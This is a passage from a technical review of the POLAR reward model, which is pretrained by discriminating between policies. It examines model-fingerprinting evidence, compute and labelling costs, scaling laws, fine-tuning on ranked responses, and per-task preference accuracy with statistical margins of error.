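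Their comparison of model sizes is more encouraging for POLAR. With models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters trained on the same text, the full classifier reached 55.6 per cent, while word counts alone gave 39.0. That is a gap of 16.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the models that differed by seed. Models of different sizes evidently differ in patterns beyond word frequency, which Suzuki and colleagues attribute to how well each model captures its training data. Model size varies much more widely in POLAR's pool, so its discriminator probably has to learn some of these patterns too.

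Newer models are still recognisable, even after fairly thorough editing. For *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) asked 799 mostly open-ended questions of one model from each of eight families, including DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Gemma-4. Their classifier identified which model wrote each original response with 81.4 per cent accuracy, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. They then had a language model paraphrase every response, cropped the beginning and end, and removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation. Accuracy fell to 55.9 per cent, a margin over chance a little under two-thirds as large as before.

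One of their experiments resembles the division by D in POLAR's ideal score. For each prompt, they averaged the embeddings of all eight models' responses and subtracted this average from each one, leaving only how each response differed from the others. This raised accuracy from 66.0 to 83.8 per cent. If all eight models give the same correct answer, the subtraction also removes that answer.

How accurately a classifier can identify which model wrote an answer also depends on the type of prompt. Modarres and colleagues tested a classifier on questions it had not been trained on. It was 95.3 per cent accurate on arguments and advice, but only 35.9 per cent on requests to rewrite a text and 39.4 per cent on requests to combine several sources, where the prompt fixes most of the content. A model continuing raw web text has a great deal of freedom, particularly after a short opening. POLAR's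 pretraining data should therefore contain plenty of information about which model wrote which text, though much of it may concern habits that a tightly specified task would suppress.

Style is easier to separate from function in code, because two differently written programs can do the same thing. In *Code Fingerprints* (2026), a classifier could find signs of the source model even in programs with identical functionality. Claude's code tended to use explicit if-and-else branches, Qwen's tended to use built-in operations such as summing a list, and GPT's had distinctive variable names. These habits don't affect whether the code works, so a discriminator that relies on them can score a broken program in the reference's style higher than a working one in another style.

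Related models are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier was 59.8 per cent accurate on four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing gives 25 per cent. Modarres and colleagues' accuracy on pairs of Llama models was 61 to 72 per cent, where guessing gives 50. They also fine-tuned models and varied the strength of the change in small steps. Versions of Llama at neighbouring strengths were almost indistinguishable, though the strongest version differed clearly from the original. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that models in the same family often share fingerprints. These results suggest that the many InternLM checkpoint pairs in POLAR's data vary greatly in difficulty, depending on how far apart the two checkpoints are.

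By contrast, sampling settings are hard to detect from a model's responses. Sun and colleagues' classifier was at most 60 per cent accurate at telling apart responses that one model had generated with two different sampling methods, against 50 per cent for guessing. POLAR's use of one fixed set of sampling settings therefore probably matters less than its choice of models.

All these classifiers had an easier task than POLAR because they learned from many labelled examples of each model and chose from a short, fixed list. POLAR must decide whether two responses match without knowing which models are possible, and in use the reference may come from a model outside the pool. We therefore can't predict from these accuracies how well POLAR tells models apart, but they do show that stylistic clues are plentiful and easy to learn.

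### The claim that POLAR measures more than surface similarity

Dou and colleagues say that POLAR measures the consistency between the policies behind two responses, whereas embedding methods capture surface similarity between the responses themselves. In the model card for *POLAR 7B Base*, the version without fine-tuning, InternLM likewise calls policy discrimination a "high-level optimization objective". On this view, style is only one sign of the policy, and a reward model trained on enough varied policies learns to infer the behaviour that produced a response.

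In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a witty one-sentence summary of *Dune*, and the reference answer is a joke about a beach without an ocean, with spice and giant sandworms. One candidate repeats the reference almost word for word but replaces the spice and sandworms with magic and dark wizards. Another uses a different joke, a comparison with *Game of Thrones*, and describes the book accurately. POLAR-7B gives the second candidate a higher score, −6.92 against −7.71 for the near-copy. A measure of shared wording would have ranked the near-copy higher.

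The gap of 0.79 is modest, equivalent to a 69 per cent preference under the Bradley-Terry formula, and comes from a single example that the developers chose. It also comes from the fine-tuned model, which had already learned from human rankings. The same problem affects their main evidence, that the finished model predicts human preferences more accurately than an embedding baseline. Before fine-tuning, the 1.8-billion-parameter version averaged 66.3 per cent on that test and the baseline 65.5, so policy discrimination alone gave hardly any advantage there.

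Surface similarity can itself be evidence that two responses came from the same policy. A reward model can match them correctly because both use the same headings, and the loss rewards that judgement exactly as much as one based on shared reasoning or factual knowledge. The strongest argument that the model learns more than surface similarity is the composition of the pool, since models of different sizes and checkpoints at different stages of training can't all be separated by house style.

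To test directly how much of the pretrained score reflects substance, researchers could have a language model paraphrase the candidates and strip their formatting, as Modarres and colleagues did, and then measure how often the pretrained reward model still picked the right one. They could also keep the style constant and change only the facts. Dou and colleagues report neither test, so the contribution of substance remains unmeasured.

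## What pretraining costs and how it scales

Policy discrimination replaces most human labelling with a large amount of computation. Dou and colleagues pretrained the smaller model, POLAR-1.8B, on 0.94 trillion tokens, which took 320 Nvidia H800 graphics processors (GPUs) 57 hours, or 18,240 GPU-hours. They pretrained POLAR-7B on 3.6 trillion tokens, almost as many as the 4.0 trillion used to train the language model it started from. This took 912 GPUs 175 hours, or 159,600 GPU-hours.

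The later stages take far less compute than pretraining. Fine-tuning POLAR-7B on human rankings takes 16 GPUs about half an hour, or 8 GPU-hours. Training a policy of 7 or 8 billion parameters against a finished reward model takes about 1,536 GPU-hours, so pretraining POLAR-7B took as much compute as roughly 100 such runs. A laboratory with only a few policies to train would never save enough compute to make up for pretraining. But InternLM has released the pretrained weights, so a developer who downloads them only has to fine-tune the reward model.

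These figures leave out the compute used to generate the text. Dou and colleagues expect it to be "considerably higher" than the compute needed to prepare ordinary pretraining data but give no number. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to generate a token and about six to train on one, by a common rule of thumb. The policies that continued raw text average about 12 billion parameters. If each wrote an equal share, generating 3.6 trillion tokens took roughly 0.9 × 10²³ operations, compared with 1.5 × 10²³ for training POLAR-7B on them. For POLAR-1.8B, generating the text took more than twice as many operations as the training. Generation probably used more GPU time than these counts suggest, because models generate text one token at a time, which uses a GPU inefficiently. However, the same text can be used to train any number of reward models.

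### Whether POLAR saves labels

Dou and colleagues argue that needing less annotation justifies the extra computing. However, their comparison table lists 40 million labels for Skywork-Reward-8B, which is far too many for the model they tested.

That number does fit a later project. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which came out in July 2025, the same month as POLAR, describes a dataset of 40 million preference pairs called SynPref-40M. The table therefore seems to give the label count of the new Skywork models, while the accuracy results in the same paper come from the old ones. Even for the new models, 40 million is too high. The main series used a curated set of 26 million pairs, and only one experimental version also used pairs from the discarded 14 million, with the labels reversed. Human annotators worked only on the first stage, which covered fewer than a million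 pairs. Language models and reward models did the rest, guided by examples that people had verified.

| Reward model | Labelled examples | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 150,000 rankings of three responses | Paid staff |
| Skywork-Reward (2024) | 81,973 pairs | People for about 14,000, AI systems for the rest |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | 26 million pairs | Public datasets, with human checking in a stage of under 1 million |
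| InternLM2-Reward | Up to 2.4 million pairs | People and AI systems |
| WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback | 15.1 million pairs | Forum votes and a public preference dataset |

POLAR used about a hundredth as many labels as WorldPM, but it is less clear whether this saved money. WorldPM's labels came from votes that forum users cast for free, while POLAR's came from salaried annotators who read three responses for every label. Each ranking of three responses also contains three pairwise comparisons, so the same work could have produced up to 450,000 pairs for a conventional reward model. POLAR also used about ten times as many human judgements as the original Skywork-Reward.

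Unlike conventional reward models, POLAR also needs a reference for every prompt in reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues had other language models write 1.25 million references. They acknowledge that references raise annotation costs when people have to write or check them.

Fine-tuning with and without pretraining on sets of different sizes would show how many labels pretraining saves. Nobody has published this test for policy discrimination, and Dou and colleagues report results only for the full 150,000 labels. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on WorldPM, using about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. On OffsetBias, a set of well-written but wrong responses, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.6 after pretraining and fine-tuning on the smallest set, but only 83.4 without pretraining, even with the largest set. On the helpfulness part of RMB, the pretrained model scored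 77.0 with 7,000 pairs, while a model without pretraining reached 78.4 with 100,000. Pretraining on votes evidently replaced many labels for spotting errors and fewer for judging helpfulness, though the three sets also differ in quality, so their sizes don't explain everything.

### The scaling law for policy discrimination

To see whether larger models and longer training would help, Dou and colleagues trained five more reward models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters, on up to 54 billion tokens. They measured the loss on examples held back from training and fitted two power laws:

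L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

L = 2.4 × C^(−0.0342)

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and C the amount of computing used in training. Under a power law, multiplying the size by a fixed factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. The fits are close, with R² (the share of the variation that the formula accounts for) at 0.9886 for size and 0.9912 for compute.

The exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly with scale. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.0425), or 0.907, a cut of about 9 per cent. Increasing the compute tenfold cuts it by about 8 per cent. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about 12 million times as many.

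If N counts individual parameters, the formula gives a loss of 0.42 for the smallest model and 0.37 for the largest, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct match therefore rises from about 66 to 69 per cent as the model grows twentyfold. If C counts arithmetic operations, the compute formula gives a loss of about 0.48 for the largest run. The two formulas should roughly agree for that run but don't, so the percentages are safer to use than the absolute values.

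Both released models lie well outside the fitted range. POLAR-7B has seven times the parameters of the largest model in the experiment and was trained on about 67 times as many tokens. The size formula predicts a loss for POLAR-7B 5.6 per cent below that of POLAR-1.8B. Dou and colleagues publish both models' loss curves but don't compare them with this prediction, though doing so would have been an easy way to test the law.

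A pure power law also falls towards zero, but the loss on policy discrimination can't, because different policies sometimes write the same thing. The real curve must flatten somewhere, and five models over a narrow range can't show where. A curve that levels off at 0.30 and passes through the same end points would differ from the fitted one by less than 0.003 between those points, but for a model with a trillion parameters it would predict a loss of 0.32 instead of 0.28.

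The bigger difficulty is that a larger network may lower the loss just by detecting more habits of punctuation and phrasing. Dou and colleagues conclude that more computing consistently gives better reward models, yet for these five models they report neither agreement with human preferences nor results in reinforcement learning. The two released models give mixed evidence, since they predict human preferences about equally well but the larger one trains better policies. The scaling law is good evidence that policy discrimination is a learnable task with room for improvement, but a developer can't use it to predict how much better a reward model ten times the size would be.

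### Learning rate and batch size

A separate set of small experiments produced formulas for two training settings, the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) and the batch size (the number of examples behind each change):

learning rate = 0.0002306 × N^0.01125 × D_p^(−0.66587) × D_rm^0.33916

batch size = 31.9032 × N^0.06944 × D_rm^0.52997

D_p is the number of tokens the original language model was trained on, and D_rm is the number used for policy discrimination. The best learning rate hardly depends on model size but falls steeply as D_p grows, perhaps because large updates would damage what the model has already learned. The best batch size grows roughly with the square root of D_rm.

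The formulas don't work as printed. Dou and colleagues say that all quantities are in millions, but that gives POLAR-1.8B a batch size of about 78,600, and they used 1,940. Counting tokens in billions and parameters in millions gives 2,021. Counting tokens in units of 2³⁰ and parameters in units of 2²⁰ gives exactly 1,940, and also reproduces the settings for POLAR-7B. While searching for the best batch size, they also raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch, but the published learning rates don't include that increase. The search covered batches of 128 to 1,024, so the batch sizes used for the released models, 1,940 and 4,343, are extrapolations.

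### How reward models scale with preference data

WorldPM offers a more direct test of scaling, because Wang and colleagues measured the loss on 12 sets of preferences from outside the forum that supplied the training data. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. All three improved steadily on deliberately flawed responses. On the six tests with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and code, the results depended on size. The smallest model failed to generalise to any of them. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, including a set of graduate-level science questions. The largest improved on all six. POLAR's scaling experiment stopped at 1 billion parameters, so it would have missed the improvement that WorldPM found only in models larger than 1.5 billion.

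Scale brought no clear benefit on the subjective tests, which included the helpfulness part of RMB, the benchmark that Dou and colleagues use as their main test of preference accuracy. RMB may therefore be poorly suited to showing the benefits of scale, which could help explain why the two POLAR models score so similarly. The results for Skywork-Reward-V2 suggest that larger models do score higher on RMB, though not by much. Within one model family, going from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, about the same range as the two POLAR models, raised accuracy from 78.1 to 81.2 per cent.

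The effect of more training on votes also depended on how Wang and colleagues measured it. In one experiment, WorldPM picked the best of 256 responses to each prompt, and another language model graded its choices. With the 72-billion-parameter version, grades on the AlpacaEval benchmark peaked after 600,000 training pairs, while grades on Arena-Hard kept improving until about 10 million. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to response length. WorldPM chose shorter responses as training went on, which suits the Arena-Hard instructions, while AlpacaEval tends to favour long answers.

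Very early in training, WorldPM already picked the preferred response 82 per cent of the time when it was the longer of the two, but only 57 per cent when it was the shorter. With more data, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose slowly. The model had learned to favour longer responses at once, but needed millions more examples to learn the exceptions. If policy discrimination follows the same course, and models learn to spot formatting and favourite words before differences in knowledge, the small gains late in pretraining could matter more than their size on the loss curve. This is a guess, but researchers could check it by testing POLAR's intermediate checkpoints on responses with the style held constant.

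For preference pairs, quality can matter more than quantity. In an experiment with an early version of the Skywork-Reward-V2 dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced a model no better than the initial one. Adding checked pairs brought steady gains. About 290,000 of them were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion, on the average of six benchmarks. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human curation.

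These results weaken the case that conventional reward models could not improve much further. On RMB, the 2024 Skywork-Reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 66.6, and the 2025 model built on the same language model scores 86.4. Both use the plain Bradley-Terry loss and no reference, so the gain of almost 20 points comes from better and more plentiful preference data. Dou and colleagues compare POLAR only with the older generation. The Skywork scores aren't directly comparable with POLAR's because the benchmark was run differently, but a developer in 2025 could have spent money on preference data instead of on generating trillions of tokens.

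Developers ultimately care about how much a reward model improves the policy's answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies this with a large reward model standing in for human judges. The large model labels pairs of responses, and smaller reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learn from between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. In one setup, a small model chooses the best of several responses, and the large model measures how much better that choice is than an average response. A formula based on the square root of a logarithm, which keeps rising but flattens quickly, fitted the results well across model sizes, levels of label noise and methods of optimisation. The same design would suit POLAR, with the number of pretraining tokens varied instead of the number of labels, and would show how much a lower loss on policy discrimination improves the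 answers.

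## Fine-tuning on ranked answers

After pretraining, POLAR can estimate which responses come from the same language model, but not which ones people prefer. Dou and colleagues therefore fine-tune it on human rankings, so that differences people care about lower the score more than other differences. Dou, Liu and colleagues' NeurIPS slides, *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), compare this stage to instruction tuning, in which a language model that can only continue text learns to carry out requests.

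### The loss for one ranked triple

Each example consists of a prompt x and three responses that an annotator has ranked. Here the letters stand for ranks rather than policies: τ_A is the best response, τ_B the second and τ_C the worst. The loss (equation 8 in the paper) is

−E[ log sigmoid( r(x, τ_A, τ_B) − r(x, τ_A, τ_C) ) ]

This is the pretraining loss with the best response as the reference, except that a person now decides which candidate should win.

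In the earlier example about the capital of France, two policies differed only in whether they usually added a full stop. With "Paris" as the reference, the ideal pretrained score was 0 for "Lyon" and about −1.5 for "Paris.", so the wrong answer scored higher than the right one. Suppose an annotator ranks "Paris" first, "Paris." second and "Lyon" third. The score of "Paris." minus that of "Lyon" is −1.5, so the annotator's preference for "Paris." has a probability of only 0.18 and the loss is 1.70, which gives this example a strong effect on training. If many such examples eventually move the scores to −0.5 for "Paris." and −4.0 for "Lyon", the gap becomes 3.5, the probability 0.97 and the loss 0.03, so the example has almost no further effect.

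The order in which the annotator ranks the two correct answers hardly matters. If "Paris." were ranked first, the loss would compare "Paris" and "Lyon" against the reference "Paris.", and the reward model would still learn to prefer the correct answer. An arbitrary choice between second and third place does more harm, because it produces a random label.

The appendix describes the negative pair differently from equation 8. In both, the first and second responses form the positive pair, but the negative pair is the second and third responses in the appendix and the first and third in the equation. Taken literally, the appendix version would compare two scores that have different references. Pretraining doesn't make such scores comparable, because adding a constant to every score with the same reference leaves the loss unchanged. InternLM's published data format for fine-tuning has one reference,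 one chosen response and one rejected response per example, which fits the equation, so the appendix is probably loosely worded.

### The data and the annotators

Dou and colleagues collected 150,000 examples. Most of the prompts came from UltraFeedback and from HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. These prompts already had two responses each, and Dou and colleagues generated a third with a model chosen at random from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, to reduce biases in the data. A smaller set of prompts came from users of online chat platforms. For these, models from the policy pool or the same four stronger models wrote all three responses.

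Company staff with relevant expertise then ranked the responses by preference and by how well they followed the instructions. They also re-ranked the pairs from the public datasets instead of just reusing the original labels.

Fine-tuning makes one pass through the data in batches of 320, which takes about 469 weight updates. Even at 5,000 tokens per example, the data would total 0.75 billion tokens, about a five-thousandth of the amount used to pretrain POLAR-7B. The learning rates, 0.00001 for the smaller model and 0.00002 for the larger, are close to those used in pretraining. Dou and colleagues tried several settings and kept the one that worked best without over-optimising, but they don't explain how they detected over-optimisation.

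### One policy or several

Dou and colleagues say in the main text and overview diagram that a single policy writes all three responses to a prompt, but the appendix contradicts this. UltraFeedback dates from 2023 and HH-RLHF from 2022, before any of the four models that supplied the third response existed, so at least two policies must have written each triple in most of the data.

The discrepancy affects the argument that connects the two stages. Dou and colleagues argue that human rankings can stand in for differences between policies: although one policy wrote all three responses, the ranking treats them as if they came from policies that meet human standards to different degrees. If one policy really did write them, this claim can be made exact. For each response, let u be the share of the policy's output that the annotator would rank below it. Compared with the policy's ordinary output,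 a response at level u is

- 3u² times as common among the best of three,
- 6u(1 − u) times as common among the second-best,
- 3(1 − u)² times as common among the worst.

Sorting one model's responses therefore creates three distributions, each of which is formally a policy. The average values of u are 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. The KL divergence from the first distribution is 0.81 to the second and 3.0 to the third. If the annotator ranks consistently and without ties, the second-ranked response comes from a policy closer to the target than the third-ranked response does, as the theory requires.

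Such a design would also have the same model write all three responses. They would share its habits of punctuation and phrasing, so the reward model could lower its loss only by detecting what the annotator had noticed.

When responses come from mixed sources, their quality varies with authorship. A response from GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 will probably beat two responses from 2022 or 2023 most of the time. It then becomes the reference, and the loss compares the two older responses, so the example amounts to an ordinary preference pair with new labels and a strong reference answer. When the newer response ranks second, the preferred candidate comes from a much stronger model than the rejected one. The reward model can then lower its loss by recognising the style of strong models, and pretraining has already made it good at that kind of recognition.

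The rankings still reflect differences between policies, but the policies are now actual models, whose differences include habits unrelated to quality. Dou and colleagues don't report how often the newer model's response ranked first, so the size of this effect is unknown. Mixing sources also helps, because three samples from one strong model may all be correct and nearly equally good, which makes their ranking close to arbitrary. Responses from different models usually differ more, so the annotator has more basis for ranking them.

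The same four models also wrote the references for reinforcement learning, and the prompts came mainly from the same two datasets, though no prompt was used in both stages. The references in those experiments were therefore similar in kind to the ones used to fine-tune the reward model.

### What the rankings can teach

Dou and colleagues write that annotators would ideally rank candidates by how far they differ from a reference that the target policy wrote. In practice, the annotators rank all three responses by quality, which can produce a different order. Suppose the best summary of *Dune*, which serves as the reference, is a joke about beaches, and the others are an equally short joke on another subject and a humourless sentence about a beach. The humourless sentence may be closer to the reference in wording and subject, but an annotator judging quality will prefer the other joke. The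 reward model then learns from this label that a change of subject matters less than a loss of humour.

Fine-tuning can mainly teach the model which departures from the reference are worse, since every candidate departs from it in some way and each ranking shows which of two departures is worse. The fine-tuned POLAR-7B makes sensible distinctions of this kind in the paper's *Dune* example. It scores a witty but overlong summary at −8.43, a concise one without wit at −8.65, and one that covers several of the novels instead of only the first at −10.36. All three score below the *Game of Thrones* joke, which meets every requirement in the prompt and scores −6.92. However, Dou and colleagues don't give the pretrained model's scores for these summaries, so the example can't show how much of this came from fine-tuning.

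Ranking by quality also brings back some of what POLAR was meant to avoid. The second response is better than the third with or without a reference, so a reward model could achieve a low loss by ignoring the reference and learning a single scale of quality, like a conventional reward model. The released model clearly still uses the reference. It gives an exact copy of the *Dune* reference 0.47, more than 7 points above the *Game of Thrones* joke, and a model that scored only quality would have little reason to separate two good jokes so widely.

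Training on rankings from annotators with different tastes encourages the model to keep using the reference. Suppose one annotator likes short answers and another likes long ones, and both rank the same short, medium and long responses. The medium response should score higher than the long one when the reference is short, and higher than the short one when the reference is long. The labels conflict only if both annotators put the medium response first and disagree about the other two.

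Fine-tuning can't teach the reward model that a candidate is better than its reference, because the annotator's favourite answer always becomes the reference and never appears as a candidate. If a policy later writes something better than its reference, the reward model has to extrapolate from fine-tuning examples in which every candidate was worse.

The same rankings could have supplied the missing examples. With the second response as the reference, the reward model could learn to score the best response above the third:

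r(x, τ_B, τ_A) > r(x, τ_B, τ_C)

It could even learn to score the best response above an exact copy of the weaker reference:

r(x, τ_B, τ_A) > r(x, τ_B, τ_B)

The second comparison conflicts with scoring closeness to a target policy, because it rewards moving away from the reference when that makes the response better. Dou and colleagues would have had to give up part of their theory to use it. With Equation 8 they keep the theory, but the quality of the references matters more.

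### Accuracy before fine-tuning

To test whether fine-tuning is necessary, Dou and colleagues measured how often POLAR-1.8B agreed with human rankings on RMB before and after it. The test supplies the top-ranked response as the reference. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Task | Pretrained only (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 64.5 | 85.5 | +21.0 |
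| STEM | 66.7 | 79.8 | +13.1 |
| Brainstorming | 63.5 | 74.8 | +11.3 |
| Role playing | 60.3 | 70.6 | +10.3 |
| Question answering | 70.4 | 80.3 | +9.9 |
| Harmlessness | 65.7 | 74.2 | +8.5 |
| Multilingual | 73.1 | 80.8 | +7.7 |
| Instruction following | 65.4 | 73.1 | +7.7 |
| Chat | 67.8 | 75.1 | +7.3 |
| Coding | 59.2 | 65.8 | +6.6 |
| Language-processing tasks | 70.6 | 68.5 | −2.1 |
| Reasoning | 92.3 | 69.2 | −23.1 |
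| Average | 66.3 | 74.0 | +7.7 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ten of the twelve tasks. The gain was largest on creative writing, where taste matters a great deal and pretraining provides no information about taste.

The large drop on reasoning is weak evidence. The percentages fit a set of only 13 questions, of which the pretrained model got 12 right and the fine-tuned model 9. Even if the two models' results differed on only three questions, all three differences would favour the same model a quarter of the time by chance. The drop also barely affects the published average, which evidently gives larger tasks more weight. A plain mean of the twelve tasks before fine-tuning would be 68.3 per cent, not the published 66.3.

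In Dou and colleagues' comparison, the pretrained-only POLAR model scored 66.3 per cent, only 0.4 points below InternLM2-Reward-20B, which has about eleven times as many parameters and learned from more than 2 million preference samples. The pretrained POLAR had not been trained on any human preferences, so Dou and colleagues are too harsh when they say it fails to reach meaningful performance.

Much of this result comes from the reference, though. When the reference is the best of the available responses, similarity to it already indicates quality, and the embedding baseline reached 65.5 per cent using similarity alone. The embedding model and the pretrained POLAR have similar averages but differ widely on some tasks. The embedding model scored 78.1 per cent on creative writing, compared with POLAR's 64.5, but only 57.1 on question answering, where POLAR reached 70.4. This suggests that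 policy discrimination measures something other than similarity of topic and wording. The comparison is rough because several of the embedding model's percentages don't fit the number of questions implied by the other models' scores, so it may have been tested on a different set.

Fine-tuning raised the reward model's score from 66.3 to 74.0 per cent, probably because the rankings taught it most of what the test measures. A model of the same size that received the rankings without pretraining in policy discrimination scored 72.6 per cent, only 1.4 points lower. Dou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning unlocks knowledge the reward model gained in pretraining, which is also consistent with the rise but fits this comparison less well.

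## Accuracy at predicting human preferences

The scores from before and after fine-tuning come from a larger test in which Dou and colleagues compared POLAR with five conventional reward models. Each question has several ranked responses. The top-ranked response is the reference, and the reward model scores the second- and third-ranked responses. It gets the question right if it scores the second-ranked response higher.

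Fine-tuning trains POLAR on exactly this task. Dou and colleagues ran each conventional reward model both with and without the reference in the prompt and kept the better result.

### Whose preferences the test measures

Most of the questions come from the RMB benchmark. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) took its prompts mainly from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They kept only English prompts and sorted them into 37 scenarios that test helpfulness and 12 that test harmlessness. Fourteen language models, from the top to the bottom of public leaderboards, wrote the responses.

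For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features that a good response should have, then scored every response on a five-point scale. Accuracy on RMB therefore mostly measures agreement with GPT-4, which is only a substitute for agreement with people. To measure how well GPT-4 agrees with people, Zhou and colleagues asked three annotators to judge a random sample of 200 pairs. The annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons and 78.0 per cent of the harmlessness ones. Responses in second and third place are probably closer in quality than the average pair, so the labels in POLAR's version of the test may match people's judgements less often than this. A five-point scale also produces ties, and Dou and colleagues don't explain how they ranked tied responses.

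RMB has two test formats. In one, the reward model picks the better response from a pair. In the other, called Best-of-N, it must score one good response above every response in a list of worse ones. Zhou and colleagues found that Best-of-N results better predicted how well a reward model selects answers on other benchmarks. POLAR's test uses neither format, so its scores can't be compared with those on the RMB leaderboard.

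Dou and colleagues also built a set of questions from real queries on online platforms and had human annotators rank the responses. They made part of POLAR's fine-tuning data the same way, which gives POLAR an advantage even with the overlapping questions removed. The paper doesn't state the size of this second question set or report separate results for it.

### The headline results

Dou and colleagues report in their abstract that POLAR-7B improves accuracy at predicting human preferences over the best existing reward models, from 54.8 to 81.0 per cent on STEM questions and from 57.9 to 85.5 per cent on creative writing. In the introduction, they also report that it beats WorldPM-72B by an average of 5.8 points.

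Skywork-Reward-27B did better than WorldPM on this test. It averaged 72.4 per cent without a reference, while WorldPM averaged about 70.5, given POLAR-7B's average of 76.3 and its 5.8-point lead over WorldPM. POLAR-7B beat Skywork-Reward-27B by 3.9 points, and POLAR-1.8B beat it by 1.6.

The two baseline figures in the abstract would also be higher if they came from the better setting for each task. With a reference, InternLM2-Reward-20B scored 60.7 per cent on STEM, and both it and Skywork-Reward-27B scored 60.5 on creative writing. Dou and colleagues probably chose one setting for each baseline by its overall average, which was higher without a reference for both models. Choosing separately for each task would still leave POLAR-7B with large leads, but they would fall from 26.2 to 20.3 points on STEM and from 27.6 to 25.0 on creative writing.

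### Results by task

Dou and colleagues give detailed figures for two of the five baselines, the larger InternLM2 and Skywork models, and show the others only in a chart. On RMB's own leaderboard, the smaller Skywork model scored 69.3 per cent overall against 60.2 for the larger one, and the smaller InternLM2 model scored 67.1 per cent against 62.9.

The table below gives accuracy in per cent. The number of questions and the plain means were calculated from the published percentages. "Embedding" is a simple measure of similarity between the candidate and the reference.

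| Task | Questions (inferred) | POLAR-1.8B | InternLM2-20B | InternLM2-20B with reference | Skywork-27B | Skywork-27B with reference | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | about 1,360 | 74.2 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.1 | 66.1 |
| Language-processing tasks | 289 | 68.5 | 70.6 | 67.8 | 71.3 | 61.9 | 62.8 |
| Chat | 177 | 75.1 | 69.5 | 62.1 | 72.3 | 67.2 | 71.1 |
| Brainstorming | 159 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 72.3 | 73.6 | 68.6 | 61.8 |
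| STEM | 84 | 79.8 | 52.4 | 60.7 | 54.8 | 52.4 | 72.9 |
| Creative writing | 76 | 85.5 | 51.3 | 60.5 | 56.6 | 60.5 | 78.1 |
| Coding | 76 | 65.8 | 63.2 | 54.0 | 60.5 | 68.4 | 47.1 |
| Question answering | 71 | 80.3 | 56.3 | 52.1 | 62.0 | 56.3 | 57.1 |
| Role playing | 68 | 70.6 | 75.0 | 67.7 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Instruction following | 26 | 73.1 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 50.0 |
| Multilingual | 26 | 80.8 | 69.2 | 64.0 | 76.9 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
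| Reasoning | 13 | 69.2 | 53.9 | 46.2 | 53.9 | 46.2 | 77.8 |
| Published average | | 74.0 | 66.7 | 64.5 | 72.4 | 70.6 | 65.5 |
| Plain mean of the 12 tasks | | 74.8 | 64.0 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 63.3 | 65.0 |

Dou and colleagues overstate these results when they write that POLAR "consistently achieves superior performance across categories". POLAR-1.8B scores below Skywork-27B on harmlessness and below both baselines on language-processing tasks. On role playing, it ties with Skywork-27B and trails InternLM2-20B by 4.4 points. With each baseline's best setting for each task, POLAR-1.8B beats both baselines on six tasks, ties for first on two and loses on four, which are the three above and coding.

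POLAR-7B does better on harmlessness, at 77.7 per cent, where it beats both baselines in either setting. It scores lower than at least one of them on brainstorming, role playing and instruction following.

### How many questions lie behind each percentage

The paper doesn't give the number of questions in each task, but for the smaller tasks it can be inferred from the percentages. All the STEM scores for POLAR and the two conventional baselines correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 84. For example, 67 correct answers give 79.8 per cent and 46 give 54.8. Their creative-writing scores fit 76 questions in the same way.

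Harmlessness has too many questions for this method, so its size has to be estimated from the published averages. If every question counts equally, a count of about 1,360 harmlessness questions reproduces the averages of POLAR-1.8B and both baselines, with and without references. Harmlessness would then make up about 56 per cent of roughly 2,425 questions in total.

That reconstruction doesn't match the description of the test. Dou and colleagues say that RMB contains 3,162 questions, and Zhou and colleagues count only 1,021 harmlessness prompts among them. The table may leave out some RMB questions and include others from the second set, or use several comparisons for some prompts. Nobody outside the team can tell without the list of questions.

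Small samples make most of the differences between individual tasks unreliable. A rough 95 per cent margin for the gap between two models is about twice the standard error of the difference, treating their results as independent. For POLAR-7B against the published baselines, this gives

- STEM: 26 points, plus or minus 14
- Creative writing: 28 points, plus or minus 14

Both leads are clearly above zero, though either could easily be half as large as reported. They are also the most favourable of twelve results, and picking the largest gaps after seeing the data tends to exaggerate them. However, the models answered the same questions and probably got many of the same ones wrong, which would make the true margins of error narrower.

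The results are equally uncertain for most of the tasks where another model beats POLAR-1.8B. On role playing, it got three fewer of the 68 questions right than InternLM2-20B. On harmlessness, it scored 1.7 points lower than Skywork-27B, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. It is safest to treat POLAR-1.8B and Skywork-27B as about equally good on these tasks.

### The effect of averaging

POLAR-1.8B leads Skywork-27B by 1.6 points on the published average, but the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the test doesn't clearly separate them. On the plain mean of the twelve tasks, the lead is 8.3 points, with a margin of error of about 5. The leads differ mainly because harmlessness, where Skywork-27B is strong, has more than half the weight in the published average and a twelfth in the plain mean.

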